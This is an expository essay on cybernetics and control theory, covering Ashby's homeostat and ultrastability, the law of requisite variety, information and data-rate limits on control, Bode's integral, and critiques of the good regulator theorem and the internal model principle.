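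In *Principles of the self-organizing system*, Ashby (1962) later denied that any system organises itself in the strict sense. He used "organisation" to mean the rule that takes a system from its present state to its next one. If that rule seems to change with the state, the observer has not yet written down the whole rule, and if it changes with something outside the system, the system has not changed itself. Complexity Digest's *Principles of the self-organizing system* (2022), which introduces a reprint of the paper, distinguishes two levels in Ashby's machine. The lower level consists of the machine's current connections, and the upper level resets them at random, which is the source of everything new in the machine's behaviour.

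### A machine of four magnets

Ashby built the machine to test his reasoning and called it the homeostat. It has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top, and the angles of the four magnets from their central positions are its main variables. It works as follows:

1. Each magnet carries a wire that dips into a trough of water with an electrode at either end. The voltage at the wire depends on the magnet's angle, and a valve circuit converts it into a current proportional to that angle.
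2. The current flows to coils that act on the magnets of the other three units, and a further coil can feed it back to the unit's own magnet. On the way to each coil, one control sets the current's direction and another sets its strength.
3. The currents turn the magnets, the new angles change the currents, and the changed currents turn the magnets again.
4. When a magnet swings about 45° from the centre, a relay closes and starts a stepping switch, which gives the unit a new set of incoming connections. Each switch has 25 positions, whose values Ashby took from Fisher and Yates's table of random numbers.
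5. The switch moves on every two or three seconds for as long as the magnet is beyond its limit.

Four switches with 25 positions each give 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. Trying them all, at one every two and a half seconds, would take about eleven days.

Capehart (1967), in *Digital Simulation of the Homeostat Modified to Show Memory and Learning*, derived the machine's equations by balancing the turning forces on each magnet. If J is the magnet's inertia, B the drag on it, S its stiffness and C the strength of the coils, the angle xᵢ of magnet i obeys

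J·d²xᵢ/dt² + B·dxᵢ/dt + S·xᵢ = C·(bᵢ₁x₁ + bᵢ₂x₂ + bᵢ₃x₃ + bᵢ₄x₄)

where the b's are the settings of the connections. When the drag is large and the inertia is negligible, the first term drops out and the equation becomes linear and first-order:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + aᵢ₃x₃ + aᵢ₄x₄

The coefficient a is Cb/B for the effect of another unit and (Cb − S)/B for the effect of a unit on itself. In Ashby's version, the switches supply values spread evenly between −1 and +1. Between switch movements, the homeostat is therefore an ordinary linear system with a randomly filled matrix, whose characteristic roots determine whether the magnets settle or run away.

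### Reversed wires and tied magnets

Ashby began with a single unit acting on itself, so that dx/dt = ax and the unit is stable whenever a is negative. He pushed the magnet aside and it came back. Then he reversed the connection, which changed a from negative to positive, and the magnet moved away from the centre until it crossed its limit. The switch moved one step and happened to land on a negative value, so the magnet returned to the centre. When he reversed the connection again, the next three positions were unstable and the fourth was stable. If half the values are negative, a search will need four or more steps one time in eight.

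In a test with two units, Ashby reversed the effect of the first on the second by hand and left the switch to control the effect of the second on the first. The magnets swung away from their central positions, and the switch settled on a value that reversed the other effect too. With both effects reversed, the loop between the units had the same overall sign as before, and the pair was stable.

After finishing the machine, Ashby set it problems he had not thought of while building it. In one test, three units were interacting stably when he joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre, so that they had to move together. This made the system unstable, and the switches moved until they reached values that made it stable with the fibre in place. When he gently removed the fibre, the system became unstable again.

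Tying two magnets together with a fibre can make a stable pair unstable or an unstable pair stable. Suppose that each magnet damps itself with a strength of −1, that the first affects the second by −1, and that the second affects the first by +4. The free pair is stable because the two self-effects have a negative sum, −2, and their product minus the product of the two cross-effects is positive, 1 + 4 = 5. If the magnets have equal drag and must move as one, the rate of change of their common angle x is x times half the sum of all four effects. This gives dx/dt = 0.5x, so the angle grows. If both cross-effects are −2 instead, the free pair is unstable because any difference between the two angles grows. The fibre prevents such a difference, and the tied pair obeys dx/dt = −3x, so these settings are stable only while the magnets are tied.

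An ordinary stable system cannot recover in this way. Time's *The Thinking Machine* reported Ashby's view that the homeostat thinks, and remarked that a seesaw, a compass needle or a sunflower also responds to changes in its situation. A compass needle swings back when someone pushes it, but it cannot change the forces that bring it back. Ashby compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot, which keeps an aeroplane level by working the ailerons on its wings. If a mechanic connects the ailerons the wrong way round, the automatic pilot keeps increasing any roll. A homeostat in its place would also increase the roll at first, but once the roll passed a limit it would start changing its connections, and if it found a suitable set in time it would level the aeroplane.

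A trainer can use the same mechanism to teach the machine a response. In Capehart's computer simulation of a four-unit homeostat, the goal was for the second variable to move down when the first was pushed up. The simulated machine had to change its connections three times before it became stable. On the first test the second variable moved up, so the trainer punished the machine by forcing another variable past its limit. This changed the connections, and on the next test the second variable moved down.

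Ashby thought living organisms find their behaviour in a similar way. He quoted the zoologist Herbert Jennings, who had directed a cloud of carmine grains at *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that lives attached in a tube. The animal first kept feeding, then bent aside, then briefly reversed the current of water at its mouth, then contracted into the tube. When the grains kept coming, it contracted again and again until it broke loose and swam away. Jennings concluded that a harmful condition makes an animal keep changing its behaviour until some change brings relief. The resemblance is close, though *Stentor* usually reacted in the same order, whereas the homeostat's settings come from a random table. Ashby also had to assume that something in *Stentor* acts like the homeostat's switches, and does so before the animal's essential variables reach a fatal value.

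### How many trials

Ashby estimated that a designer must get at least a thousand settings right together to stabilise a linear system of a thousand variables, but has to specify only about six things for an ultrastable system of that size. The ultrastable system is much less work to design, but it may have to search a long time for stable settings.

Let p be the chance that a new arrangement is stable, and suppose that each arrangement is independent of those before it. The machine always makes one trial. With probability 1 − p that trial fails, and the machine is back where it started, with the same average number of trials, m, still to come. So

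m = 1 + (1 − p)·m

which gives m = 1/p. Ashby obtained the same result by summing the series p + 2p(1 − p) + 3p(1 − p)² and so on. For two parts with random effects, the chance of stability is 1/4, and the search takes four trials on average. If each part damps itself, so that the chance is 3/4, it takes one and a third.

The homeostat only roughly meets the condition of independence. When one magnet crosses its limit, only that unit's switch moves, and the other three units keep their connections. A new arrangement therefore shares most of its matrix with the one that just failed. The switches also have a fixed list of positions, so if no combination suits the circumstances, the search never ends.

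Ashby's random samples suggested that p falls as the system grows, which would make 1/p rise. Capehart measured the effect by running two tasks with different numbers of units. In the first, the machine had to find connections that stayed stable when he reversed one unit's effect on itself. The second was the training task.

| Task | Units | Runs | Runs that adapted | Mean changes of connections in those runs |
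|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 2 | 10 | 9 | 1.2 |
| Reversal | 4 | 10 | 6 | 6.2 |
| Reversal | 7 | 5 | 2 | about 20 |
| Training | 4 | 9 | 6 | 2.8 |
| Training | 7 | 5 | 2 | 7.5 |
| Training | 10 | 9 | 0 | none adapted |

The averages leave out the runs that Capehart stopped before they succeeded, so they understate the time that large machines need. Capehart also gave the larger machines an advantage by making every unit damp itself in machines with four or more units, but not in the two-unit runs. When he let the self-effects of a four-unit machine take random signs, one of nine runs adapted on the first task and none of nine on the second. There were too few runs to show how fast the time rises as units are added, but it clearly rises. Battle, in *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, simulated a robot with a homeostat inside it and also found that adding units increased the time taken.

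Ashby calculated how long an animal would need to find a single arrangement that is stable in many environments. Suppose an arrangement has a one in ten chance of being stable in any given environment, independently of the other environments, and finding a stable one for a single environment takes a second. Finding one that is stable in three environments would then take a hundred seconds, and finding one for twenty would take 3.2 billion centuries. Ashby concluded that brains do not work like an enlarged homeostat, and that an infant who waited for one arrangement to supply all its adult behaviour at once would wait for ever.

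### A thousand parts

In the second edition of *Design for a Brain* (1960), Ashby shows where the difficulty lies with the example of a system of 1,000 parts, each with an even chance of success in any one second. The time until all of them have succeeded depends on how the parts are related.

If all thousand parts must succeed in the same second, the chance each second is 1/2 multiplied by itself a thousand times. By the 1/p rule, the average wait is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, a number with 302 digits.

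If the parts take turns, each starting when the one before it has succeeded, every part needs two seconds on average. The whole takes about 2,000 seconds, or just over half an hour.

If all the parts try at once, and each keeps its success while the others go on trying, about 500 are still trying after one second, 250 after two, 125 after three and one after ten. On average, the last part succeeds after a little over eleven seconds.

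In all three cases, the parts work at the same speed and have the same chance of success on each try. The search takes half an hour or eleven seconds, rather than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, when a part can keep a success while others are still failing. The homeostat's units cannot do this, because every unit acts on every other. Three units may have connections that would work with a stable fourth, but if the fourth runs away, it pushes them past their limits and their switches discard those connections.

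A part can stay adapted only if changes in the other parts seldom upset it. According to the index of Ashby's journal on ashby.info, as more parts adapt, correcting another becomes more likely to upset some of them, so the system may settle with a fixed percentage of its parts adapted. To estimate this percentage roughly, suppose that each new trial succeeds half the time and would ruin k successes on average if all the other parts had adapted. When a fraction f of them have adapted, a trial gains half a success and loses kf on average, so progress stops when f reaches 1/(2k). With k = 1, only about half the parts are adapted. If k is below 1/2, f can rise all the way to 1. The parts can therefore affect one another, as long as the disturbance from each trial stays small however many parts there are.

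Complete independence would not work either, because an animal has to coordinate its actions. Ashby gave the example of a learner driver who can only just keep a car in the middle of the road, and who veers towards the pavement when changing gear. With practice, the driver can change gear without affecting the steering, while still using both to make the same journey. Ashby also cited Charles Sherrington's experiments on dogs with a severed spinal cord, in which a weak reflex from the tail did not interfere with the stepping reflex. Reflexes that were independent when weak, however, could interfere with each other when either was strong.

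Ashby explained this changing independence by variables that stay constant for part of the time. While a variable is constant it passes on no changes, so it breaks every loop that runs through it. The parts on either side can then adapt separately, and the connection is still there when the variable starts to change again. The brain cannot achieve this by itself, because many of its loops pass through the world outside. *Adaptation in the multistable system* (Ashby, 2008), a reissued chapter of the later edition, contrasts environments whose subsystems affect one another as much as possible with those whose subsystems affect one another little. Dividing the brain into separate parts helps little in the first kind, because the environment reconnects them.

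The homeostat also lacks memory. If it adapts to one environment, then to a second, and then returns to the first, it has to search again from the beginning. Capehart gave his simulation a memory that stored each successful matrix under one of four classes of situation, so that it could try the matrix again when a similar situation arose. The machine doesn't need a second search when it has a stored solution, but it still has to find that solution once.

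### Going to equilibrium and surviving

Ashby's 1962 paper appears to contradict his warning that uncoordinated activity usually destroys a system. In it, he claimed that every isolated, determinate system with unchanging laws will develop organisms adapted to their environments. His argument, which Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization* reproduces, starts from the premise that systems in general go to equilibrium. Most of a system's states are not equilibria, so the system passes from many possible states to a few. It therefore selects, in the objective sense that "it rejects some states, by leaving them", and keeps others by staying in them.

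The two claims are compatible because a system can reach equilibrium with its essential variables outside their limits. The driverless car, for example, is in equilibrium once it comes to rest in a ditch.

Capehart stated two conditions for the switches in an ultrastable system. While any essential variable is outside its limits, no position of the switches is an equilibrium, and once all the variables are inside, every position is. If the switches are fixed, an unstable homeostat drives its magnets to one side and leaves them there. If the switches are free, they keep moving while the magnets are outside their limits, so the whole machine can come to rest only with an arrangement that holds the magnets within them. The machine discards unstable arrangements and keeps stable ones, reusing the same parts. Ashby's two claims therefore describe the same process, the first for a single arrangement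 and the second for the machine that goes through many.

The premise that systems go to equilibrium is still too broad. Cosma Shalizi's notebook *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972* gives chaotic Hamiltonian systems as the counterexample. These are idealised mechanical systems without friction, and some never come to rest.

The gap in Ashby's argument is easiest to see in a machine with four states. If state 1 leads to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, and 4 to itself, the machine ends in state 4 wherever it starts. If 4 leads back to 1 instead, the machine is still determinate, but it cycles forever and eliminates no states. Selection requires that different states lead to the same one. In a Hamiltonian system they never do, and a group of starting states always fills the same volume in the space of possible states, however much the motion stretches and folds it. Friction shrinks that volume. The homeostat has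 friction from the water in its troughs, and its switches keep no record of the arrangements they discard.

Much of Ashby's argument still holds for systems in which different states can lead to the same next state. If a machine has a million states and a random draw decides where each one leads, on average only about 1,250 lie on cycles, and every path ends in one of those cycles. The machine therefore eventually stops visiting nearly all its states, though it will often repeat a long cycle instead of coming to rest. Shalizi's proposal to replace "equilibrium" with "attractor" allows for such cycles.

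### Stable arrangements that do harm

An arrangement that ends the search may be only barely stable, holding the magnets where they happen to be but failing at the next push. Ashby showed that random disturbances tend to remove such arrangements. If an arrangement has a chance h of surviving each disturbance, it lasts 1/(1 − h) disturbances on average. Suppose the search is equally likely to produce a fragile arrangement with h = 0.5 and a sturdy one with h = 0.99. The fragile one lasts two disturbances on average and the sturdy one a hundred, so in the long run the machine has a sturdy arrangement about 98 per cent of the time.

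Disturbances do not help if the limits are in the wrong places, or if the switches respond to the wrong variables. The machine then settles just as firmly, and nothing prompts it to search again. Ashby admitted that such an ultrastable system may pursue an unsuitable goal, or do nothing while its essential variables approach a fatal value. He pointed out that animals have the same weakness. They spit out strychnine because it is intensely bitter, but they have no defence against a poison without taste or smell. He described a seven-year-old girl born without a sense of pain. She had broken and dislocated an arm without complaint, and her mother, smelling burning flesh, had found her leaning calmly against a hot stove.

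Even with suitable limits, trial and error depends on some warning before the damage is done. Ashby imagined a homeostat connected to a powerful spring that would drag the magnets away if they passed through one particular state. The machine would do nothing to avoid that state, because its connections change only after a magnet has gone too far. Hunters' traps and poisoned bait exploit the same weakness in animals. The first dose of poison has to be lethal because an animal that survives it can learn to avoid the bait.

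## What a regulator needs: responses, information and a model, from 1956

A homeostat can try only the connections its switches supply, and it reacts only after a magnet has passed its limit. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) works out how much a regulator can achieve with the responses it has, leaving aside how it finds them. Ashby used "regulator" to mean a part that acts to keep chosen variables within limits despite disturbances. His examples range from a thermostat to an unarmoured fencer who must parry each thrust with a suitable movement.

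### Counting responses

Ashby treated regulation as a game between two players. The first makes a move that represents a disturbance. The second, the regulator, sees that move and responds, and a table gives the outcome of each pair of moves. The regulator tries to keep the number of different outcomes as small as possible, ideally to a single safe one.

In this example, a disturbance may leave a dial's single hand at any of the twelve hours. The regulator's three responses are to leave the hand alone, turn it back one hour or turn it back two. The table shows the hour where the hand ends up, with the regulator's best choices in bold.

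| Disturbance leaves the hand at | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it | 1 | 2 | **3** | 4 | 5 | **6** | 7 | 8 | **9** | 10 | 11 | **12** |
| Back one hour | **12** | 1 | 2 | **3** | 4 | 5 | **6** | 7 | 8 | **9** | 10 | 11 |
| Back two hours | 11 | **12** | 1 | 2 | **3** | 4 | 5 | **6** | 7 | 8 | **9** | 10 |

With these choices the hand always ends at 3, 6, 9 or 12. No single response brings the hand to the same hour from two different starting points, so three responses can produce a given outcome for at most three disturbances. Twelve disturbances therefore lead to at least 12/3 = 4 outcomes under any strategy.

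The same count gives a minimum of r/c outcomes for r disturbances and c responses. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety, variety being the number of distinguishable states or actions. If V stands for the logarithm of each number, the law becomes

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

On the dial, in logarithms to base 2, this is 3.58 − 1.58 = 2 bits, which corresponds to four outcomes.

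Ashby's law of requisite variety gives only a lower limit on the number of different outcomes that remain after regulation. His example has nine disturbances and three responses, so the minimum is three outcomes, but the entries in his table don't allow a regulator to reach it, and the best strategy leaves five.

The law also requires that no response give the same outcome for two disturbances. If a response can merge up to k disturbances into one outcome, the minimum falls to r/(kc). A tortoise's shell turns many blows into the same harmless result, so the tortoise needs few responses. The fencer has no such protection and must answer each thrust separately.

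Having many responses does not help unless they match the disturbances. Ashby showed this with a second version of the law, which uses entropy (H), a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and twelve equally likely hours have 3.58. The corresponding condition then gives

H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) − H(response) + H(response, given the disturbance)

If the regulator of the dial picks one of its three responses at random, an observer who knows the disturbance can predict the response no better than one who doesn't. The last two terms therefore cancel, and the outcome is as uncertain as the disturbance.

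Ashby pointed out that the law does not depend on experiment. It is a theorem about how entries can be arranged in a table, so no invention can get around it. But it does not show which table describes a real system, whether the remaining outcomes are safe, or how a regulator could find the right responses. The number of disturbances and outcomes also depends on which ones an observer treats as different.

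These gaps matter in Ashby's boldest application of the law. He argued that it limited Hitler's control over Germany, commonly said to be total, to "just 1 man-power". That figure depends on the same action having different effects in different circumstances. A single decree may well have the same effect in thousands of circumstances, and Ashby did not show otherwise. He left his statement to be tested in the future.

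### Information about the disturbance

In the game, the regulator sees every disturbance before responding. A real regulator has to obtain that information, and Ashby concluded that its capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a communication channel. He compared this with a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that the amount of noise a correction channel can remove from a message is limited by the amount of information the channel carries.

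One of Ashby's exercises concerns a general who faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers report to him, each sending 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at 2 bits a letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 per cent of the ten million he would need. Better reports would not be enough, because he can dictate only 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, or 360,000 bits a day. The comparison assumes that every enemy manoeuvre needs its own response.

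It also matters where a regulator gets its information. A thermostat cannot detect someone approaching with a cold flask, and receives no information until the water starts to cool. Ashby argued that such a regulator can never be perfect, because the better it holds the temperature constant, the less information the temperature provides about disturbances. The regulator has to let small errors through so that it can prevent large ones. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) describes how a cow avoids part of this problem. A centre in its brain increases heat production when the blood cools, but the skin detects a cold wind earlier, so heat production can increase before the blood cools.

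In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, calculated how much information can improve control. A controller is open-loop if it acts without regard to the state of the system, as a hand brake does, and closed-loop if it responds to that state. They proved that

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I

where ΔH(closed) is the reduction in the system's entropy with feedback, ΔH(open) is the largest reduction possible without it, and I is the information the controller has about the state. Each bit of information can therefore remove at most one additional bit of uncertainty.

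The simplest example is a system that is equally likely to be in state 0 or state 1, with a controller that can only leave it or flip it. If the controller acts blindly, the state remains as uncertain as before. If the controller can see the state, it flips every 1 to 0 and removes the whole bit of uncertainty. A sensor that is wrong 11 per cent of the time supplies about half a bit of information, and flipping whenever it reads 1 removes about half a bit of uncertainty.

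Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* defines the open-loop term as the largest entropy reduction over all possible initial distributions of the state. The bound would be false if the term used only the actual initial distribution. Suppose there are four equally likely states, 0 to 3, and two actions. Action A moves states 0 and 1 to 0 and leaves the others alone, while action B moves 2 and 3 to 0, 0 to 2, and 1 to 3. Without information about the state, either action removes half a bit of entropy. A controller that knows only whether the state is in the lower or upper pair has one bit of information, yet it can always reach state 0 by using A for the lower pair and B for the upper. This removes two bits, more than the half bit from open-loop control plus the controller's one bit. The theorem still holds because action A removes a whole bit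 when the state is equally likely to be 0 or 1, which raises the bound to two bits.

*Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) mentions an extension of the bound to other measures of cost and uses a related method to reduce drag in a turbulent flow. Touchette and Lloyd noted that control requires more than reducing entropy.

### How many bits an unstable system needs

An unstable system makes old information less useful at every step, because any uncertainty about its state grows along with the state. Suppose that

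x(t+1) = 4x(t) + u(t)

where u is the correction. The controller knows only that x lies somewhere in an interval 1 unit long, and without new information that interval will be 4 units long after one step. If a sensor sends 2 bits, it can report which quarter of the original interval contains x. That quarter grows back to a length of 1, so the controller has gained nothing. With 3 bits the sensor can report the correct eighth, and the uncertainty halves at each step. With 1 bit it doubles.

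This is the data-rate theorem in its simplest case. *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (2016) recounts that a controller can keep a system with a single unstable root A bounded if and only if it receives more than log₂ A bits per step. With several unstable roots, the minimum is the sum of the base-2 logarithms of their sizes. A system with roots 4, −2 and 0.5 therefore needs more than 2 + 1 = 3 bits per step. The root of 0.5 adds nothing because deviations in that direction die out by themselves.

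The bit rate has to exceed the minimum because real systems keep receiving new disturbances. If the uncertainty quadruples at each step (a root of 4) and an unknown push then adds an interval of length w, a controller with 3 bits per step can hold the uncertainty at 2w. With exactly 2 bits, the minimum, the uncertainty grows by w every step, without limit.

The argument resembles the one about the dial, except that the disturbances multiply at each step and the regulator must keep up with them. But the exact formula is for linear systems with noiseless channels. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) states that in nonlinear systems, holding the state near a point, holding it in a region and stabilising it from anywhere are fundamentally different problems. For linear systems, similar methods solve all three and give the same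 minimum.

When the channel is noisy, the receiver must also correct its mistakes quickly enough. With an ordinary message it can take as long as it needs, but with a root of 4, a mistake about the state grows fourfold at each step until it is corrected. In *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, Sahai and Mitter therefore used a stricter measure of capacity, which requires the chance of still being wrong about a message to fall fast enough as the message gets older. They found that every unstable root requires its own reliable stream of messages.

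Practical schemes may need a data rate above the minimum. *Input-to-state stabilization of linear systems under data-rate constraints* (2026) derives a rate that is sufficient to stabilise continuous-time systems with unknown disturbances, but generally higher than necessary. Engineers can make the excess as small as they like by fitting the encoding to the system's structure.

### Bode's integral

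A linear feedback loop cannot suppress disturbances at every frequency, even with perfect measurements. Wiener later described this as a trade-off between suppressing slow and fast disturbances, but Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, had published an exact form of it in 1945.

Let S(ω) be the factor by which the loop multiplies a disturbance of frequency ω that enters at its output. Without feedback S is 1, and a value of 0.1 means that the loop reduces the disturbance to a tenth. If the parts of the loop are stable when it is open, and its gain falls quickly enough at high frequencies, Bode's result is

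∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0

The logarithm is negative where the loop suppresses disturbances and positive where it amplifies them. The negative and positive areas are equal, so suppressing disturbances at some frequencies amplifies them at others.

Wiener's loop of three identical parts becomes unstable at a gain of 8. With a gain of 4, the loop reduces very slow disturbances to a fifth of their size, but it doubles disturbances at the critical frequency, where the returning wave is half a cycle late. With a gain of 7, it reduces very slow disturbances to an eighth but multiplies those at the critical frequency by eight.

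In principle, a designer could make the amplification negligible by spreading it over a wide enough range of high frequencies, but real sensors and motors work only up to some frequency. Reducing disturbances to a tenth over a band 10 units wide requires amplifying others by an average factor of only 1.26 if the amplification is spread over 100 units, but by a factor of 10 if only 10 units are available.

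Feedback has less scope to reduce disturbances when the system is unstable. In discrete time, if each correction takes effect one step later, the average of log₂|S| over all frequencies equals the sum of the base-2 logarithms of the unstable roots' sizes. For the system with a root of 4, that average is 2, which is also its minimum data rate in bits per step. A linear controller for that system must therefore multiply disturbances by at least four at some frequency, however much information it receives.

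### Does a regulator have to be a model?

Conant and Ashby also claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. If this were true, an engineer would have to build a model before building a regulator, and a brain that keeps its owner alive would have to contain a model of the environment. According to *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, Conant and Ashby's paper has more than 1,700 citations.

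Conant and Ashby found it hard to define a model. A table-top replica of Chartres cathedral is clearly one, but they could move by small steps from it to a map of an underground railway and then to purely mathematical relations without finding a natural boundary. They admitted that adjusting the definitions might make almost any assertion true, including their own title.

In their proof, the state of the system and the regulator's response together determine an outcome, and the best regulator is the one that gives the outcomes the lowest entropy. Suppose that in one state such a regulator sometimes chose a response leading to outcome A and sometimes one leading to outcome B. If A is at least as common as B overall, always choosing the response that leads to A in that state would make the probabilities of the outcomes more unequal. This would lower the entropy, so the original regulator cannot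 have been the best. A shift from 60 and 40 per cent to 70 and 30, for instance, lowers the entropy from 0.97 to 0.88 bits. In each state, therefore, all the responses the best regulator uses must lead to the same outcome, and a simpler regulator could use just one of them.

The proof shows that the simplest of the best regulators gives a fixed response to each state of the system. On the dial, such a regulator turns the hand back by the remainder left when the hour is divided by three. The resulting list of twelve instructions, one for each hour, is a model in Conant and Ashby's sense, although it contains nothing about what moves the hand or where it is likely to go next.

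Conant and Ashby further weakened the claim in their title by acknowledging that some equally good regulators are not models, though they described these as unnecessarily complex. They also began with a set of good outcomes but measured success by low entropy, which means consistent outcomes, whether good or bad. A driverless car that always ends in the same ditch would meet that measure.

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth objected that the theorem's proof assumes perfect knowledge of the system's state, and that a regulator that copies the state as its response would count as a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues added in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that the theorem allows a regulator that gives the same response in every state. The proof remains valid, but these objections undermine the conclusion that regulators must represent how the world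 works.

### When a memory becomes a model

Wentworth then looked for conditions that would force a regulator to store a real model. In his version, the regulator first receives some data, keeps a summary and discards the rest. Later it receives information that determines which task it faces, and it has to act on the summary.

A coin with an unknown bias illustrates the argument. Someone tosses it ten times, and the regulator must later decide whether to accept a bet on the next toss, at odds it does not know in advance. There are 1,024 possible sequences, but the order does not matter, so the regulator needs to keep only the number of heads. It cannot keep less, because for any two different counts there are odds at which it should accept the bet in one case and refuse it in the other. The eleven possible counts correspond exactly to the eleven sets of probabilities that the data can support.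 If the regulator knew it would only have to guess heads or tails at even odds, it could store a single bit recording which had come up more often.

Wentworth proved the general result under four conditions:

1. The regulator makes the best possible decisions.
2. It has to keep information from the first stage until it acts.
3. It stores as little as it can without making worse decisions.
4. The later tasks are varied enough that any two different conclusions about the system would call for different actions in at least one of them.

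The summary must then encode the probabilities of the system's possible states given the data, and nothing else. This is a much stronger sense of "model" than a fixed list of responses, but the conditions are also demanding. A regulator with plenty of memory could keep all the data, and one that makes good but imperfect decisions falls outside the theorem. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* relaxes a different assumption, allowing chance to affect the outcome even after the system's state and the response are fixed.

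### Cancelling a disturbance completely

Control engineers reached a different result about models from the study of persistent errors. Suppose a draught cools a water bath by 1 degree a minute, and the thermostat corrects half the deviation each minute:

x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.5·x(t) − 1

The bath settles 2 degrees too cold, a lasting error like that of Maxwell's moderators. His true governors removed the error, and a running total s of all past deviations does the same here if the apparatus also subtracts a quarter of that total:

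x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.5·x(t) − 0.25·s(t) − 1

s(t+1) = s(t) + x(t)

The bath now settles at the set temperature, with s at −4, which supplies the missing degree of heat each minute.

The running total works because it can hold a constant value when the deviation is zero. The controller's input is then also zero, but its output still has to cancel the draught, so it must be able to generate a constant signal by itself. For a disturbance that rises and falls in a regular wave, the controller needs a part that can oscillate at the same frequency without any input.

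Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham generalised this argument in 1976 as the internal model principle. They considered linear systems whose disturbances belong to a known family, such as constants or waves of a given frequency. For the error to die out completely, and to keep doing so after small changes in the system, the regulator must use feedback from the error and contain a part that can generate that family of disturbances. The need to tolerate small changes rules out regulators that depend on exact calibration. A heater fixed to add 1 degree a minute would also cancel this draught, but any change in its output would leave a permanent error.

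The principle is compatible with Ashby's claim that a regulator driven by errors can never be perfect, because Ashby's regulator responds only to the present outcome, whereas the running total preserves information from errors that have since disappeared. If the draught is constant, the errors of the first few minutes provide all the information the controller needs. If it changes unpredictably, new errors have to occur before the total can adjust.

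The "model" here represents the disturbance and may contain nothing about the rest of the system. It can be as simple as a running total. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) argues that this principle and Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem both define an internal model so loosely that the term covers systems that use none. Still, the principle, unlike the theorem, specifies what an engineer should build.

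### Attributing beliefs to a regulator

Researchers in artificial life have built many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) reconciled these agents with the idea that regulators need models. They did so by treating the model as partly a matter of interpretation. They treat an agent and its environment as one system, and an observer chooses which of its states are good. The agent is a good regulator if, from some starting point, the whole system stays in good states for ever.

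A simple thermostat shows how the theorem works. Each minute, the room warms by 1 °C if the heater is on and cools by 1 °C if it is off. The thermostat then switches the heater off if the room is at 21 °C or more, and on otherwise. If the room starts at 19 or 20 °C with the heater on, or at 21 or 22 °C with it off, it stays between 19 and 22 °C.

An observer can therefore interpret "on" as a belief that the room is at 19 or 20 °C, and "off" as a belief that it is at 21 or 22 °C. These beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who thinks the room is at 19 or 20 °C and turns on the heater expects it to be at 20 or 21 °C next. If the next reading is below 21 °C, that person can conclude that the room is at 20 °C. The thermostat's new state, "on", is consistent with this but less precise, because it means 19 or 20 °C.

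Virgo and colleagues proved that such an interpretation exists for every good regulator in their sense. When the agent is in a given state, the observer attributes to it the belief that the environment is in one of the states that can accompany that state while regulation continues. The interpretation is not unique. The heater above can also cycle forever between "on" at 20 °C and "off" at 21 °C, and an observer who considers only that cycle will attribute more precise beliefs to the same thermostat.

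The theorem does not require the best possible regulation or full knowledge of the environment, but Virgo and colleagues proved it only for deterministic systems that change in discrete steps. It also applies to a doorstop, which has only one state, so the observer can attribute only a single, unchanging belief to it. Virgo and colleagues called this model trivial and contrasted it with that of a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. They rejected Conant and Ashby's advice that a designer should always start by building a model.

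### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, asked what an agent must have learned if it can achieve many different goals. They defined a world model as an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities, the chances that an action in a given state leads to each possible next state. Other researchers define world models more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term can refer to video generators and learned simulators, and that even a rule for choosing actions can be seen as containing an implicit model.

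Their method infers the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose an action has an unknown chance of leading to a certain state. An experimenter can give the agent a goal that it can satisfy in either of two ways, by reaching that state at most k times in 100 attempts or more than k times. A competent agent will choose the more likely alternative. As the experimenter raises k, the agent's choice switches near the expected number of successes, which reveals the probability.

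Let n be the greatest number of subgoals that the agent can pursue in sequence, and let δ be its failure rate, so that its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For a transition with true probability P, Richens and colleagues proved that the error in the recovered estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.25 for n = 10, 0.075 for n = 100 and 0.024 for n = 1,000. For a rare transition with a probability of 0.01, the maximum error at n = 100 is 0.015, which is more than the probability itself, so the agent may know nothing about some rare events. Richens and colleagues also proved that one cannot infer anything definite about the transition probabilities from the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate results, even if it always chooses correctly.

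They tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption about the failure rate. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer sequences of goals. This suggests the method may work for agents that are competent only on average, though the environment was tiny.

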